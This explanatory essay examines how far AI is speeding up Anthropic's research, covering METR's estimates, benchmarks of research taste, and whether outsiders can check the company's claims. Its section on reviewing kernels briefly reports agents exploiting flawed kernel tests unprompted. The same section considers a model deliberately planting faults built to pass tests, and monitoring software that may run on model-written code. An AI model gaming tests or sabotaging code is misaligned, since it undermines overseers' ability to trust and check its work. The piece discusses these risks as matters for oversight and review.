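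METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. So if Anthropic's progress has doubled, AI seems to have helped mainly by improving the company's methods and software, and its help in adding chips has contributed little so far. That could change when the AMD order arrives.

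### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Models improve because labs use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each used to provide half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate.

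Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the square-root model, improving methods three times as fast with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it took four to nine times as much at first and perhaps takes ten times as much now, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speedup of about 12 times from the newest internal models.

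A tenfold speedup for researchers is a much stronger claim than a port done 60 to 120 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, it is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up was at most a tenth of the original total. Anthropic thinks that is plausible and describes choosing a direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. But its March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, who had Mythos Preview at the time, gave a median of only about 4 times, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Cotra's estimate also depends on how much computing power and labour can replace each other, which nobody has measured well.

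### Google DeepMind's different account

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. One of the lab's leaders later called self-improvement a major factor in that progress.

Both statements could be true. If improvements become harder to find, a lab needs ever more labour to maintain its old pace, and AI may be providing that labour. Progress would then look steady even though the lab now depends on AI.

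Google DeepMind may also have gained less from AI than Anthropic has, or the two companies may measure progress differently. METR's figure of 1.4, found with all developers' models, is at least a reason not to assume that Anthropic's figure holds for the whole industry.

### Choosing what to try

On AMD's rack, Claude had a clear goal and a way to measure its progress. Researchers often have neither, and have to rely on what they call research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth months of work.

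*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of AI research, the ability to choose experiments once someone else has set the problem. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the score. The model then reads the results and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on the chip.

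Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to work with the same agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so the newer models mainly reach a good result sooner.

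This kind of skill may help a lab more than extra chips would. A bigger cluster lets researchers run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait for the results of one round before planning the next. A model that learns more from each experiment needs fewer rounds.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked scores, so the results may not carry over to research without them. Broader tests from METR suggest that this difference matters. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. This length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving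 exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models do poorly at judging research plans too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

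*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with papers people published in the same fields. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions researchers went on to pursue, but much worse at turning them into the specific approaches the papers took. Agreement with other researchers is an imperfect standard, since a very good idea might be one nobody else had. Still, models with excellent taste would probably match the papers more closely.

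Anthropic's internal data show both progress and a large remaining gap. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful detour, then asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

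Anthropic replies that good taste may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it. In one of its projects, agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, and the agents closed 97%. The agents designed every experiment, and their work cost about $18,000. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

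The AMD port is a task with a clear score. It adds a practical example to strong evidence that AI can do such engineering quickly, but it doesn't help settle whether AI can choose what to research.

### Who reviews the code underneath the models?

Everything a lab does with a model runs on kernels, including the tests used to decide whether the model is safe to release. If a faulty kernel made a model slightly more willing to help with a dangerous request, speed measurements and mathematics questions wouldn't reveal it. A lab that safety-tests a model on one kind of chip and serves it on another should therefore repeat the tests on the second, even if the port took only three days.

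Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone read the kernels that Claude wrote for AMD's chips. In general, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they can merge. Anthropic checked retrospectively and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because engineers had missed those bugs, but most would still have got through.

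A second reviewer helps only if it catches bugs the first one misses. If two independent reviewers each catch a third of the bugs, 44% get past both. If the second is a similar model that misses the same bugs, 67% do. Claude reviewing Claude's code is probably somewhere in between, so it would be valuable to have a person or another company's model review it too.

Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find, because whoever plants a fault can design it to pass the tests. There is no sign that Claude did anything like this on AMD's rack. But agents have already exploited flawed kernel tests without being told to, and Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors. Software that monitors a model for such behaviour may also run on code the model wrote.

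Kernels are at least easier to check than most software, because each has a fixed calculation to carry out. The serving software around them is a bigger worry because it handles the model's weights and customers' text and can send data over the network. It makes sense to focus scarce human review there.

### Can outsiders check such claims?

An outside review has questioned Anthropic's statements about its own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

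Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR could read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

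The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's registration statement says the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it has already met it.

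Anthropic had different incentives in its two kinds of report. A large speedup impresses investors, but in a risk report it can bring the company closer to a limit it has set for itself. Amdahl's law shows that a port can be 60 times as fast while research as a whole is less than twice as fast, but the incentives are a good reason for someone else to check both figures.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's published assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers, so readers often can't see why METR was convinced. Mowshowitz points out that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

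The AMD claim would be much easier to check than a claim about research as a whole. An evaluator with access to the logs and speed measurements could confirm the main facts without revealing any of Anthropic's code.
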